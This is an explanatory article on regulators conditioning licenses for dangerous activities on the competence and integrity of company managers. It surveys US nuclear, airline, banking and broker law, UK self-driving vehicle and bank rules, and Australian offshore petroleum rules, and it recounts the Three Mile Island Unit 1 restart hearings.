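# Fitness-of-management conditions in licensing high-risk technologies

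## What a fitness-of-management condition is

A fitness-of-management condition makes a regulator's permission for a dangerous activity depend on who runs it. In the plainest case, a regulator has shut a plant after a serious failure. The owner has repaired the equipment, rewritten the procedures and asked to restart, but the regulator replies that the plant will stay shut as long as the same managers run it. Whether a regulator may do this, and whether it makes anyone safer, are old questions in nuclear power. Since the incidents of 2026, they also concern frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

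### Licenses and the ways to lose one

A license is official permission without which an activity is unlawful. In the National Archives' text of the US *Administrative Procedure Act*, the term covers permits, certificates, approvals, registrations, charters and any "other form of permission", so the document's name hardly matters. A license condition is a requirement that comes with the permission, and a company that breaks one risks a penalty or the loss of the license. The Act counts conditioning a license as part of licensing, alongside granting and revoking it, so a regulator that adds a condition about managers is making a legal decision even if its letter is mildly worded.

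Suspension stops the activity for a time but leaves the license in place, while revocation ends the license. Before doing either, a federal agency must normally give the company written notice of the facts at issue and a chance to put things right. The National Archives text has two exceptions, for willful violations and for cases in which "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". A serious accident will often fit the second, and the regulator can then shut the plant before holding a hearing.

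A regulator cannot keep a plant shut for as long as it likes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian reactors, accepted in its *Memorandum and Order* (1985) that the law obliges it to lift an immediate shutdown once it has adequately resolved the concerns that led to the shutdown. By that reasoning, a restart condition about managers has to be based on a concern about managers. If the agency shut the plant only because of a cracked valve, a new valve should be enough to allow a restart.

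Regulators use revocation mostly as a threat. In *TMI-1 Restart*, a 1984 report on a Pennsylvania reactor, NRC staff had to go back to the early 1960s to find a license revocation or refused renewal that seemed to be based on the operator's character.

The law is less clear on renewal, which many license holders must apply for when a fixed term ends. Winders (2022), in *Administrative License Renewal and Due Process*, describes this area of law as a source of serious confusion. It can be unclear whether refusing to renew a license is more like rejecting a new applicant or revoking an existing license. Unlike a new applicant, who may have built nothing yet, an existing operator has a plant and a payroll. The US firearms and explosives bureau (ATF) has settled the matter by rule for explosives dealers. Under ATF's *§ 555.71 Opportunity for compliance*, the holder gets the reasons and 15 days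 to respond before a refused renewal, as before a revocation, with exceptions for willfulness and the public interest.

A regulator can also review a licensee's management when a license comes up for renewal. In a ruling on Georgia Tech's research reactor, published in the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances* (1995), the Commission held that management "unfit or structured unacceptably" would be cause to deny the renewal or to demand changes. Past misconduct counted only if it bore on the managers at the time. A licensing board authorized the 20-year renewal in April 1997, in the NRC's *Georgia Institute of Technology* (1997).

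### Five instruments

Regulators have five ways of influencing who runs a licensed company. People tend to conflate them in public debate, but the five differ in who makes the decision and in the consequences of a refusal.

| Instrument | Who decides | When | What the company loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness test on entry | The licensing agency | Before the activity begins | The license; the plant never opens |
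| Standing approval of senior posts | The regulator, on a candidate whom the company proposes | Whenever a named post changes hands, even if nothing has gone wrong | The appointment, and the license if it installs the person anyway |
| Removal order | The regulator or a tribunal, usually after a hearing | After misconduct by a named person | Penalties or its license, if it keeps the person on |
| Restart condition | The regulator that suspended the license | While the activity is at a standstill | Income, for every further day of closure |
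| Informal pressure ending in a resignation | On paper, the company's own board | At any time, but above all while an application or investigation is open | Nothing in law; in practice goodwill, speed and perhaps the application |

The regulator applies the entry test when it knows least about the applicant. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2232*, as published by Counsel Stack, an applicant for a reactor license must supply facts about its technical and financial qualifications and "the character of the applicant". The NRC must then predict how the applicant will behave. Under its *§ 50.40 Common standards*, it considers whether the procedures, the equipment and the rest of the plan give reasonable assurance that the applicant will comply with the rules. But managers leave, and a license can outlast several sets of them, so standing approval repeats the test at each appointment. The regulator can do this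 without accusing anyone or proving wrongdoing.

A removal order is an accusation against a named person, who may lose their career over it, so both the company and that person have reason to fight it.

A restart condition puts pressure on a company because the plant stays shut until the condition is met. The company can contest the condition, but it must keep paying wages while the plant is idle, and winning may cost more than giving in. The NRC imposed such conditions after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. As the federal appeals judge Stapleton (1985) recounted in *In Re Three Mile Island Alert, Inc*, the undamaged reactor had to stay shut until the agency's staff certified that the operator had met every short-term condition. The damaged reactor's former operators also needed the Commission's consent, with a couple of named exceptions, to hold a responsible post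 at the undamaged one. They still needed consent after the restart, so for that group the condition worked as standing approval. The instruments can easily overlap in this way. They can also be temporary. In June 1983 NRC staff wanted anyone whose integrity was in question kept off safety work until investigators had finished, unless the company could show that the person could stay.

When a regulator applies informal pressure, there is no formal decision to appeal. For example, an official tells a director that the agency has lost confidence in the company's leadership. The board considers the company's pending application, and the chief executive resigns. The regulator can truthfully deny having ordered anything, and the company avoids a published finding. Outsiders never learn whether the regulator had the power to demand the resignation.

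### Competence and integrity

Fitness of management means having both the competence and the integrity to run the activity safely. In its 1985 order, the NRC treated competence as having the technical means to run the plant safely, judged by the company's staff, resources and organization. Integrity, which American nuclear law calls "character", was harder to define. The NRC settled on candor, truthfulness, willingness to obey the agency's requirements, and acceptance of responsibility for public health and safety. Only behavior with a rational connection to safe operation counts, which would include forging a test record but not an executive's divorce. The agency should generally consider the whole pattern of behavior, including what the company did to correct itself.

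A company that stores liquefied gas might employ forty experienced engineers, spend freely on maintenance and have no history of leaks. If it misses a round of valve tests and its operations director writes in the log that they took place, it passes on competence but fails on integrity. If it instead had six engineers for the work of forty, and a director who reported every missed test the same day, it would fail on competence and pass on integrity.

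The example also shows that a company's fitness is separate from a person's. Suppose the director acted alone and the board dismissed him when it found out. The company may well be fit even though he is not. If the chief executive had made it known that she didn't want to see missed tests in the log, dismissing the director would change very little. NRC staff took a similar approach in 1984, drawing on a licensing board's ruling on a Texas plant. Under this approach, only a limited group of employees has enough responsibility to affect the character of the whole organization, and the regulator should weigh their role, how serious and frequent their failings were, and how the company responded when it discovered them. Removing the responsible individual may leave the company's character intact.

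Personnel changes do not always cure a company's defects, although the staff went on to write, "Assumedly, personnel changes can always cure defects in corporate character." New managers who inherit the old budget and bonus scheme have the same reasons to cut corners. In its Georgia Tech ruling, the Commission allowed for a fault that no replacement would cure. The campaign group that opposed the renewal complained that the head of radiation safety worked under the reactor's director, whose operations he was supposed to check, and replacing both people would not have changed that arrangement.

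### The case for looking at managers

Inspecting the plant is not enough, because nobody can inspect all of it. According to an archived NRC fact sheet, specialists carry out 10 to 25 routine inspections at each nuclear plant in a year, and "it would be impossible to review every aspect of licensee performance". The agency picks a sample according to risk, past experience and its own requirements. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimates that inspectors sample perhaps as few as one task in 20, and reasons that each problem they find stands for 19 that nobody found. That reasoning would hold only if inspectors chose their tasks at random, and they don't. But even if the true share were several times larger than the group's estimate, most of the work would go uninspected.

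Managers largely determine the conditions for work that inspectors do not see, because they set the budget, staffing and schedule. An inspector can write up a skipped test much more easily than a decision, made eight months earlier, to run the maintenance department with half a crew. In 1985, the Commission described what it expects management to provide as "climate, resources, attitude, and leadership", of which only resources are easy to count.

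According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #39*, NRC inspectors rely in large part on interviews with plant workers and on paperwork those workers prepared. The inspection process assumes that this information is accurate, and a separate office investigates anything that seems suspicious. The Union is a critic of the NRC, but the agency's own appeal board had also acknowledged a "heavy dependence on the licensee for accurate and timely information", in a passage that NRC staff cited in 1984. This dependence makes dishonesty a different failing from incompetence. If an incompetent operator keeps an honest log, the incompetence will eventually show up there, but a dishonest operator makes the log unreliable, along with every inspection that relied on it.

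### The case against

The first worry is scapegoating, which regulators can encourage without meaning to. The 1984 staff report gives a company credit for being willing to remove top officials who are, or may be, involved in wrongdoing. A board that reads this will see the advantage of blaming someone early. It may blame whoever signed the false record, while whoever made honest record-keeping impossible stays in their job.

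Regulators also have little skill in choosing managers. They employ engineers, lawyers and inspectors, few of whom have hired anyone to run a plant. They also have little guidance on how to judge a manager. The appeal board admitted that it had no precise standards, spoke of "the slippery concept of management competence" and said that judging character always involves largely subjective factors. The staff added that no NRC regulation spelled out the statute's character requirement, whereas the broadcasting regulator had a rule on the subject. Most of these instruments give the regulator only a veto, and rejecting a bad candidate takes less skill than finding a good one. But an agency that has approved a manager has a reason to defend him when something next goes wrong. The process can also be very slow. As Stapleton noted, the Three Mile Island hearings took 155 days where the NRC had expected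 60, although some of those days were spent on equipment and emergency planning.

Loose standards make political misuse easier. A government that dislikes an executive's opinions, or wants a friend in the job, can present the matter as a doubt about character. The rational-connection rule, notice, a hearing and the courts all guard against this, but an agency may dispense with advance notice whenever the public interest requires it, and a government acting in bad faith would claim that it does. This objection applies most strongly to informal pressure, where there are none of these protections. A judge can at least review the reasons attached to a written condition, so the danger of misuse is more a reason to use the formal instruments than to stop assessing management altogether.

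### What counts as evidence

Statutes set out a regulator's power over managers, but the regulator may never have used it. Court and tribunal rulings show where that power ends, though only in disputes that somebody could afford to fight. The record of how regulators behave when nobody sues is patchier, because the company often gave in and both sides chose what to publish. None of these sources can establish whether plants ran more safely afterwards. That takes studies of effect, but a company that replaces its managers after an accident tends to replace equipment, training and procedures in the same months, so any improvement has several possible causes.

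## What licensing statutes say about managers

Licensing statutes vary in how much they cover managers. US banking laws explicitly let a regulator order a failing bank to dismiss its directors. The NRC has ordered nuclear companies to take people off licensed work, but the licensing sections of its statute never mention managers. The laws on American airlines, British self-driving vehicles and Australian offshore petroleum fall between these two.

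### Nuclear power in the United States

The NRC's character test comes from section 182a of the Atomic Energy Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under the title *License applications*. The section requires applicants to supply whatever information the NRC decides it needs about their character, or about "any other qualifications" the agency thinks appropriate, but it doesn't require good character. The agency therefore decides how closely to look at managers. The phrase "any other qualifications" would probably let it look at them even if Congress had left out the word "character".

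The applicant is usually a company, which has no technical ability or honesty apart from that of the people who run it. The NRC therefore has to look at those people, but only as evidence about the company. It licenses control-room operators individually, but not the vice president they report to.

The NRC applies the test mainly when a company seeks a license, but it can apply it again later. At any time before the license expires, it may demand further written statements to help it decide whether to modify or revoke the license. Section 186 allows but does not require the NRC to revoke a license for any condition that would have justified refusing it, whether the NRC learns of the condition from a report, a record, an inspection or "other means". If a record of lying to inspectors would have justified refusing the original application, the NRC can revoke the license over the same record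 fifteen years later, even if the current managers had nothing to do with that application.

The Act also allows a government takeover. If the NRC has revoked a license but finds that the public convenience and necessity require the plant to keep running, it can order someone to take possession of the plant and operate it until a new license takes effect. The owner receives compensation. A takeover would change the management, but because the license must be revoked first, it doesn't help a regulator that only wants a different plant director.

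The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordinarily uses an order modifying the license. *Orders*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), sets out the procedure. The NRC must state the alleged violations or the "potentially hazardous conditions or other facts" that it thinks justify the action, so it can act even if nobody has broken a rule. The recipient has 20 days to answer under oath and may demand a hearing. In urgent or willful cases, the order can take effect at once. The recipient may then argue that it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error", but the presiding officer cannot suspend it while considering that challenge. Even if the officer agrees with the recipient, the order stays in force until the Commission has considered the matter.

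A company can also consent to an order. It then gives up its hearing and its right to challenge in court what it agreed to, and the order is as binding as one issued after a full hearing. That may suit a company that wants to reopen, but it is much worse for the manager who must leave. If the NRC addressed the order only to the company, the manager must request a hearing as an outsider whose interests the order may harm, and must meet the agency's rules on who can intervene. Neighbors and campaign groups can use a similar right. Section 189 entitles anyone whose interest a license amendment may affect to a hearing on request, so a company that accepts a condition about its managers may still face a long public dispute over it.

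These powers all work through the company, and by 1990 the NRC had decided this was not enough. That year it proposed a rule that would apply to individuals directly (the proposal is attached to *Re*, a 2002 email from Evans to an NRC colleague). Until then, the NRC had fined licensees or ordered them to remove a person from licensed work at the plant where the violation happened. But the person could look for a job at another plant, often without the NRC or the new employer knowing what he had done. Former employers often kept quiet, partly because they feared lawsuits.

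The NRC adopted its deliberate misconduct rule in August 1991. The current version, the eCFR's *Deliberate misconduct*, covers licensees, applicants, their employees, and contractors who knowingly supply goods or services for licensed work. They may not deliberately cause a violation, or do something that would have caused one if nobody had caught it. They also may not submit information that they know to be incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the NRC. The agency extended the rule in 1998 to close a gap that had appeared five years earlier. It had granted a license based on false information from an applicant's consultant. When it found out, it could revoke the license but had no authority to act against individuals who were not its licensees. The NRC has since repeated the prohibition in part 53, a newer set of reactor licensing rules, where the eCFR's *Deliberate misconduct*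 also covers companies that hold approvals for standard reactor designs.

A person who breaks the rule may face a civil penalty or what the NRC calls an order "restricting future involvement" in licensed activities. Under the 1990 proposal, the NRC could ban someone for a set period or until they had completed training, require them to notify the agency before returning, or require them to tell any prospective nuclear employer about the order. It could also order the employer to remove the person, supervise them more closely, or explain any decision to rehire them. The NRC planned to send every reactor owner a list of people under such orders twice a year. It expected fewer than five cases a year, compared with more than a hundred serious enforcement actions of all kinds.

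The factors the NRC said it would weigh in these decisions included the person's level in the organization, the safety consequences, any personal or corporate gain, and how far management was to blame. Its examples included a company officer who tells employees to give the agency false information, and a supervisor who dismisses someone for raising safety concerns. Under its enforcement policy, the NRC would not punish an individual for conduct that management failures had caused, which at least recognizes the scapegoating problem.

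The rule concerns integrity and has little to do with competence. The proposed version would have covered "careless disregard" of NRC requirements, but as Evans noted, the agency soon narrowed it to deliberate violations, where the person knows the rule and breaks it anyway. A plant director who lets maintenance lapse through honest misjudgment does not violate it. To deal with him, the NRC has to act against the company, arguing that it no longer has the technical qualifications for its license.

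The company may then object that the agency is imposing a "backfit", a new requirement for a plant that already has its license. The NRC's definition of a backfit covers the organization that runs a plant as well as its equipment. The agency must generally show that a backfit's safety benefit justifies its cost, unless the public would otherwise lack adequate protection. The 1990 proposal acknowledged that orders about individuals could raise this issue. The agency could overcome the objection with good evidence of danger, but might struggle if it had only a low opinion of the plant director.

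### Airlines in the United States

An American airline needs economic authority from the Department of Transportation and a safety certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is part of the department. Each involves a different test of management.

Under the economic test in the U.S. Code's *Air Carrier Certificates*, the Secretary of Transportation must find that a passenger airline is "fit, willing, and able" to provide the service and obey the rules before issuing a certificate. For an all-cargo airline, the Secretary must issue the certificate within 180 days unless he finds the applicant unfit. If the evidence about a management team were evenly balanced, the Secretary would therefore have to deny a certificate to a passenger airline but issue one to a cargo airline.

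This phrase doesn't mention managers either, but the Department of Transportation has built its fitness test largely around them. According to its *U.S. Air Carriers*, officials first assess competence by asking whether the key personnel have enough business and aviation experience, and whether the team as a whole has the background for the particular kind of flying it proposes. They then check the airline's plans and finances. Finally, mostly to assess integrity, they check the compliance record of the company, its owners and its managers for safety violations or consumer fraud.

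Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines an airline's key personnel broadly. The term covers the directors, the president, the chief executive, every vice president, the heads of operations, maintenance and finance, and the chief pilot. It also covers advisers and consultants to management, even part-time ones. The fitness test therefore still applies to a disgraced executive who gives up his title but keeps running the airline as a consultant.

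The FAA sets more exact requirements for a smaller group of people. Part 119 of its regulations requires an airline that flies large scheduled aircraft to have a director of safety, a director of operations, a director of maintenance, a chief pilot and a chief inspector, and it sets minimum qualifications for most of them. According to the Allied Pilots Association, a pilots' union, a director of operations must hold an airline transport pilot certificate and have spent at least three of the past six years in a supervisory or managerial job with operational control over large airplanes. Part 119 does not list the chief executive among these positions. A separate FAA rule requires the airline to name an accountable manager (the FAA's term is "accountable executive"), who answers for safety and controls the money and staff needed for it, but the rule sets no qualifications for that person.

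Lambert (2020), in *Contributing to Crashes*, points out that when the FAA revokes an airline's certificate, little stops the people behind it from forming a new company with a clean record. Under the 2008 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA may refuse a certificate if the applicant fills a key post with someone who controlled an airline that lost its certificate, or who held a similar post there. Lambert explains that this rule applies to individuals who "materially contributed" to the revocation, so a chief pilot who spent two years warning the owners about falsified training records should be able to work again. The rule does little about a manager whose old airline gave up its certificate before the FAA began to revoke it.

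An airline has to remain fit after it starts operating. The U.S. Code provides that the Secretary "shall" amend, modify, suspend or revoke a certificate, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, if he finds the airline no longer fit. This wording is stricter than that of the Atomic Energy Act, under which the NRC "may" revoke a license. The Secretary still has plenty of discretion, because the duty arises only once he finds the airline unfit, and he can then choose a mild amendment over a revocation.

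At the end of its first year of flying, an airline must send the department a progress report that lists its senior managers and key technical staff, with updated résumés if there have been substantial changes. After that, it must promptly notify the department of any major change in the management team. This falls short of standing approval, because the airline doesn't have to wait for permission. The department can ask for more information and reopen the question of fitness, but the new managers may already have started work.

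If an airline stops flying for any reason, its economic authority is automatically suspended, and the authority ends if the airline does not resume service within a year. The airline must file updated fitness information at least 45 days before it wants to fly again, and it may not restart until the department agrees. The department can therefore review the managers again at a time when the airline needs its consent.

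### Self-driving vehicles in Britain

Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 to create a licensing system while the industry was still small. Under the Act, the company legally responsible for how an authorized vehicle drives itself must be of good repute, in good financial standing, and capable of carrying out its duties competently. The Act provides for a similar test for companies that operate vehicles with nobody on board in charge of the driving, such as robotaxis.

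Under Britain's Goods Vehicles (Licensing of Operators) Act 1995, a regulator deciding whether a haulage company is of good repute must consider relevant convictions of the company and of its officers, employees and agents. Haulage firms also need a transport manager who is personally of good repute and professionally competent. If the rules for self-driving vehicles follow this model, a company's repute will depend partly on who runs it. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not itself require this, and leaves most of the detail to regulations.

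The Act provides for companies to nominate one person to answer for the safety information they give the government. That person can be criminally liable, alongside the company, if the information is false or the company withholds something important. This gives one manager a strong reason to be honest, but it isn't a test of fitness, and the Act does not let the government choose the person.

If a company stops meeting its requirements, the government may change, suspend or withdraw the authorization. It can also issue compliance notices and fines. It has no stated power to demand a new chief executive, although it could say that it would consider the company of good repute only if it appointed one. In June 2025 the government announced that it planned to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme, and to implement the full system in the second half of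 2027.

### Offshore petroleum in Australia

Australia amended its offshore petroleum law in 2021 to increase scrutiny of companies that hold drilling rights, called "titles". When a company applies for a title or wants to take one over, the decision-maker must now consider whether the company is suitable, which includes its technical and financial capacity, its past performance and the record of its officers. The same test applies when someone acquires control of a company that already has a title. The law generally treats a 20 percent stake as control, and the buyer needs approval before the deal goes through.

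The test therefore depends on ownership. If its shareholders stay the same, a title holder can replace its whole senior team, or its managers can become worse at their jobs, without triggering the test.

The amendments are loosely connected to the Montara disaster. In August 2009, a well at the Montara oil field in the Timor Sea blew out and leaked oil and gas for more than ten weeks. The government's commission of inquiry concluded that the operator, PTTEP Australasia, had not come within a "bull's roar" of sensible oilfield practice. This was a failure of competence among the people running the well, and a suitability test might in principle exclude a similar company. But the amendments came twelve years later, and their more immediate cause was the *Northern Endeavour*, an aging production vessel that the government had to take over when its small owner went into liquidation, leaving taxpayers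 facing the bill for closing it down. That helps explain why the 2021 law deals so much with money and changes of ownership, and so little with the appointment of the people who manage wells.

Once a company holds a title, the offshore safety regulator has a general power to give it directions. Whether this includes directing the company to replace its drilling manager is open to interpretation.

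### Banks and brokers

Banking has the most developed rules on managers. A healthy American bank can mostly hire the executives it likes. But under 12 U.S.C. 1831i, which Congress passed in 1989 during the savings-and-loan crisis, a bank that falls short of its capital requirements or is otherwise in "troubled condition" must give its regulator at least 30 days' notice before it adds a director or employs a senior executive. Banks in "troubled condition" include those with one of the two worst grades on the examiners' five-point scale. The regulator may refuse if the person's "competence, experience, character, or integrity" suggests that the appointment would be against the interests of depositors or the public.

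Removing a banker who is already in the job is harder for the regulator. Under 12 U.S.C. 1818(e), it must prove misconduct, such as a violation of law or an unsafe banking practice, and a result of that misconduct, such as a probable loss to the bank or a profit for the banker. It must also prove that the banker was personally dishonest or showed a willful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. The banker gets a hearing. If the bank or its depositors need protection sooner, the regulator can suspend the banker immediately, and the banker has ten days to ask a federal court to lift the suspension. A removal order normally bars the banker from every insured bank in the country. Under this test, an executive who makes one disastrous but honest decision should keep the job, while one who ignores years of warnings might not.

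Under 12 U.S.C. 1831o, the regulator may require a significantly undercapitalized bank to elect a new board, hire qualified executives whom the regulator approves, or dismiss directors and senior executives. The regulator doesn't have to show that the people dismissed did anything wrong. The power to dismiss covers only people who had held office for more than 180 days when the bank became undercapitalized, so it doesn't reach a chief executive who had just been hired to rescue the bank. Dismissed executives can ask for reinstatement, but they must prove that keeping them would materially strengthen the bank.

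In Britain, no bank, whatever its financial health, may put someone in a senior management role until a regulator has approved them as a fit and proper person. This requirement is part of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in 2016, after the financial crisis and the scandal over rigged interest rates had shown how hard it was to hold senior managers responsible. The regulator may attach conditions to its approval, limit it in time or later withdraw it, and can also ban a person from the industry.

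Each application includes a statement of the manager's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in an area assigned to a manager, the regulator can act against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This addresses the excuse that the problem was in another department. Below the senior managers is a larger group of staff whose fitness the bank itself must certify every year. In July 2025, the Treasury proposed removing the certification rules from the statute and letting the regulators replace them with lighter requirements. The approval of senior managers matters more for a licensing condition, although opinions differ on whether it has improved how banks behave.

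The American system for stockbrokers is cruder and requires less judgment. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which some people have proposed as a model for AI, is a private body that regulates brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The securities laws automatically disqualify a person from working for a member firm after certain events, including any felony conviction in the past ten years, certain court injunctions, a ban by another financial regulator, and a willful false statement in some kinds of regulatory filing. A firm that still wants the person must apply to FINRA, which may agree on condition that someone supervises the person closely.

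With a list of disqualifications, the regulator does not have to predict how anyone will behave. A list also leaves less room for favoritism, since a felony conviction counts equally against the government's friends and its critics. But it only excludes people whom another authority has already caught, and it does not test whether an executive with a clean record is competent.

### Express and inferred power

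| Regime | Words that apply to managers | Whom they cover | When the test applies | What the regulator may do | Basis of the power over managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | "Character of the applicant"; technical qualifications; ban on deliberate misconduct | The company; for misconduct, also employees and contractors | On entry, and later through orders or revocation | Order people off licensed work, restrict their future work, change or revoke the license | Inferred from general safety powers; express in regulations for misconduct |
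| US airlines | "Fit, willing, and able"; qualifications for named posts | The company, through its key personnel; holders of required posts | On entry, continuously, and after a stoppage | Refuse, limit, suspend or revoke authority | Inferred from the statute; express in regulations |
| Self-driving vehicles in Britain | Good repute; competence | The company | On authorization and for as long as it lasts | Change, suspend or withdraw authorization; fine | Inferred, unless regulations add to it |
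| Australian offshore petroleum | Suitability, including officers' records | Applicants, buyers of titles, new controllers | When a title or control of its holder changes hands | Refuse; give general directions | Express at those points, inferred at others |
| US banks | "Competence, experience, character, or integrity" | Directors and senior executives | On appointment at a troubled bank; removal at any time | Veto, remove, ban, order dismissals | Express |
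| UK banks | Fit and proper person | Senior managers; certified staff | Before appointment, then continuously | Refuse, attach conditions, withdraw approval, ban | Express |
| US brokers | List of disqualifying events | Anyone who works for a member firm | When the event happens | Exclude, or admit under supervision | Express |

Banking law expressly lets regulators remove a director, but the NRC has to infer its authority over individuals from several general provisions. In its 1990 proposal, it relied mainly on section 161 of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets it issue rules and orders "as it may deem necessary" to govern licensed activities, to protect health and minimize danger. It reasoned that if a person's presence undermines safety, an order about that person is an order about the activity. To justify giving orders to people who held no license, it drew on broadcasting law, where the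 courts had allowed the regulator to do so under similar wording.

The argument is reasonable, but the NRC acknowledged that few court cases had considered how far its general authority went, and that most of those had done so in passing. The consultant's case three years later showed another weakness. The statute may have been broad enough to cover him, but the agency had not yet written a rule that did. A regulator that relies on an inferred power may discover such a gap only when it tries to act.

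Airline law also leaves unclear whether the regulator can force a change of managers. The FAA can amend an airline's operations specifications, the detailed terms under which it flies, whenever safety and the public interest require it. The airline normally gets at least seven days to comment and another 30 before the change takes effect, but in an emergency the FAA can act at once. The specifications listed in the eCFR cover aircraft, routes, airports and maintenance intervals, followed by "any other item" that the FAA finds necessary. The agency could argue that this includes replacing the director of maintenance. The airline would reply that a list of aircraft and routes is unlikely to include a power to dismiss people, and it might well win.

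When a regulator's power to impose conditions about managers is only inferred from the statute, a company can argue that the power doesn't exist and, if that fails, that the facts don't justify using it. The first argument has become more attractive in the United States since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges should decide what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to the agency's reading. Wording like "as it may deem necessary" still gives the NRC some protection, because the Court accepted that Congress can give an agency discretion within limits. A regulator with only a duty to promote safety would be much more vulnerable to this argument.

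Inferred power appeals to regulators because it comes with fewer tests. To remove a banker, the agency must prove misconduct, its effects and a guilty state of mind. The NRC may be able to have a nuclear manager taken off licensed work by showing only that it has lost reasonable assurance that the plant will operate safely with that person there. This makes it easier to act against people who are merely incompetent, whom the banking statute largely protects from removal. It also means that managers can't look up in advance what would get them removed.

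Congress was willing to let bank regulators dismiss executives without proof of fault partly because it could tie that power to a bank's capital ratio falling below a set level. A regulator with a grudge can't easily change that ratio. The NRC and the FAA have no comparable single measure of a reactor's or an airline's safety, so a law giving them the same power would have to rely much more on their judgment.

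## The Three Mile Island Unit 1 restart hearings

The NRC spent almost six years judging whether one company's management was fit to run a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The plant had two reactors. Unit 2 suffered a severe accident on March 28, 1979. Unit 1 was undamaged and already shut for refueling, but the NRC kept it shut until 1985, largely because the agency doubted the people who ran the plant. The NRC said it had never examined a utility's management so extensively. Stapleton put the record at more than 100,000 pages.

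A Licensing Board of one lawyer and two scientists held the hearings and issued its decisions in installments. An Appeal Board reviewed them, and the agency's five commissioners had the final say. The parties included the state of Pennsylvania, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a local group called Three Mile Island Alert, and a Pennsylvania couple, Marjorie and Norman Aamodt. They cross-examined the company's managers at length.

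### A test without a standard

On July 2, 1979, the NRC ordered Unit 1 to stay shut pending a hearing. A second order, CLI-79-8, issued on August 9, set out what the hearing would cover. Among other things, the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, had to demonstrate its "managerial capability and resources" to run Unit 1 while cleaning up Unit 2. This put the burden of proof on the company rather than the NRC.

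In March 1980, the Commission gave the Licensing Board three broad questions: whether the company had enough staff and resources and a suitable organization, whether the accident had raised doubts about its competence that it needed to resolve before restart, and whether it could run Unit 1 safely while decontaminating Unit 2. The Commission added 13 narrower issues, such as how the company's record of violations compared with the rest of the industry's, and whether any individual manager's actions during the accident had revealed a deficiency.

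The Commission set no passing mark. It told the Licensing Board to "apply its own judgment", as the Appeal Board recalled in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Decision* (1984).

The Commission had hoped for a decision within eleven months, but the Licensing Board took two years to issue its first one, in August 1981. The Board found in the company's favor on management and attached ten conditions. Until then, the hearing had mostly been about technical ability. Over the next three years it became an inquiry into whether the company was honest.

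### The April 1981 examinations

The Commission's 1979 order required Unit 1's operators to retrain and take new examinations. Some of them cheated on the NRC examinations in April 1981. Shortly before the Licensing Board issued its August decision, NRC staff warned it that they were investigating two senior operators. The Board issued the decision but kept the right to revisit it, and reopened the hearing within weeks. It appointed a Special Master, a temporary judge, to take evidence on the cheating.

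The Special Master reported in April 1982 that senior managers had not encouraged or condoned the cheating, or known about it at the time. But he held them responsible for their staff's negative attitude toward the NRC's examinations, which he thought had led to the cheating. The Licensing Board accepted most of his findings but disagreed about the cause. It thought the company had not made clear which managers were responsible for training, and had not applied its usual quality checks to training and testing.

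This disagreement affects the remedy. There was a case for replacing the managers if they had taught their staff to despise the examinations, but a clearer organization chart and some audits might be enough if nobody knew who was in charge of training. The Board chose audits in July 1982, when it again favored restart on conditions that did not require anyone to leave a post. Independent auditors had to examine the training program for two years, instructors had to meet set criteria, training managers had to visit classes unannounced, and the company had to check samples of examination answers for signs of cheating.

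By then Unit 1 had a new operator. General Public Utilities (GPU), the parent company of Metropolitan Edison, had set up a subsidiary called GPU Nuclear to run all its reactors, and the subsidiary took over the license in January 1982. The Commission told the Licensing Board to assess GPU Nuclear's management instead of Metropolitan Edison's. How much had changed remained in dispute for the rest of the case. GPU Nuclear hired many new people, but William Kuhns and Herman Dieckamp, GPU's chairman and president at the time of the accident, kept those jobs.

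### The leak-rate records

Operators at Unit 2 had to measure leakage from the reactor's cooling system every 72 hours. If it exceeded one gallon a minute, they had to start shutting the reactor down. In May 1979, a former Unit 2 control-room operator, Harold Hartman, told NRC staff that he and his colleagues had been faking the tests for months with their supervisors' knowledge. They repeated a test until it produced an acceptable number, adding water or hydrogen to the system if necessary, and threw away the bad results.

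This was more serious than cheating on an examination. NRC staff concluded in October 1979 that leakage had exceeded the limit for the six days before the accident. Unit 2 should therefore have been in cold shutdown when the accident happened.

As Judge Adams recounted in his dissent from Stapleton's opinion, the NRC began investigating only after Hartman repeated his claims on television in March 1980. It stopped about a month later, when the Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry, and NRC staff then discouraged the other parties from raising the subject at the hearings. The Licensing Board approved the company's management in 1981 "subject to" the outcome of the criminal inquiry.

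In February 1984, Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one criminal charge over the leak tests and no contest to six others. The federal prosecutor told the court that an operator had once shown three supervisors a test with too much leakage, and that they had told him, with an obscenity, that they did not want to see it. He also said that his evidence did not indicate that Kuhns, Dieckamp or any director or officer of GPU Nuclear had known about the falsification. The Commission later relied heavily on that statement. Adams thought it should not have, because the prosecutor had not said that these people were innocent, his evidence was secret, and he made the statement at a plea hearing. The company may have bargained for the statement as part of its plea.

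### Which managers had to go

GPU reassigned people without waiting for an order. It had sued the manufacturer of the Unit 2 reactor, and the trial produced many internal documents that raised new doubts about GPU's honesty. In April 1983, NRC staff announced that they were reconsidering their support for GPU's management. Less than two months later, GPU promised that no one who had been licensed to operate Unit 2 would operate Unit 1, except Michael Ross, Unit 1's manager of operations. In November, it added three outside directors to GPU Nuclear's board and moved the subsidiary's president, Robert Arnold, to non-nuclear work.

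The Commission responded on January 27, 1984, with a notice to the parties (copy accompanying a letter from Senator Russell Long, 1984). The three commissioners in the majority took the tentative view that separating some GPU employees from nuclear work could serve as an interim solution while investigators finished their inquiries. They did not list those employees, but they said that, on the information then available, Kuhns and Dieckamp would not have to leave, even temporarily.

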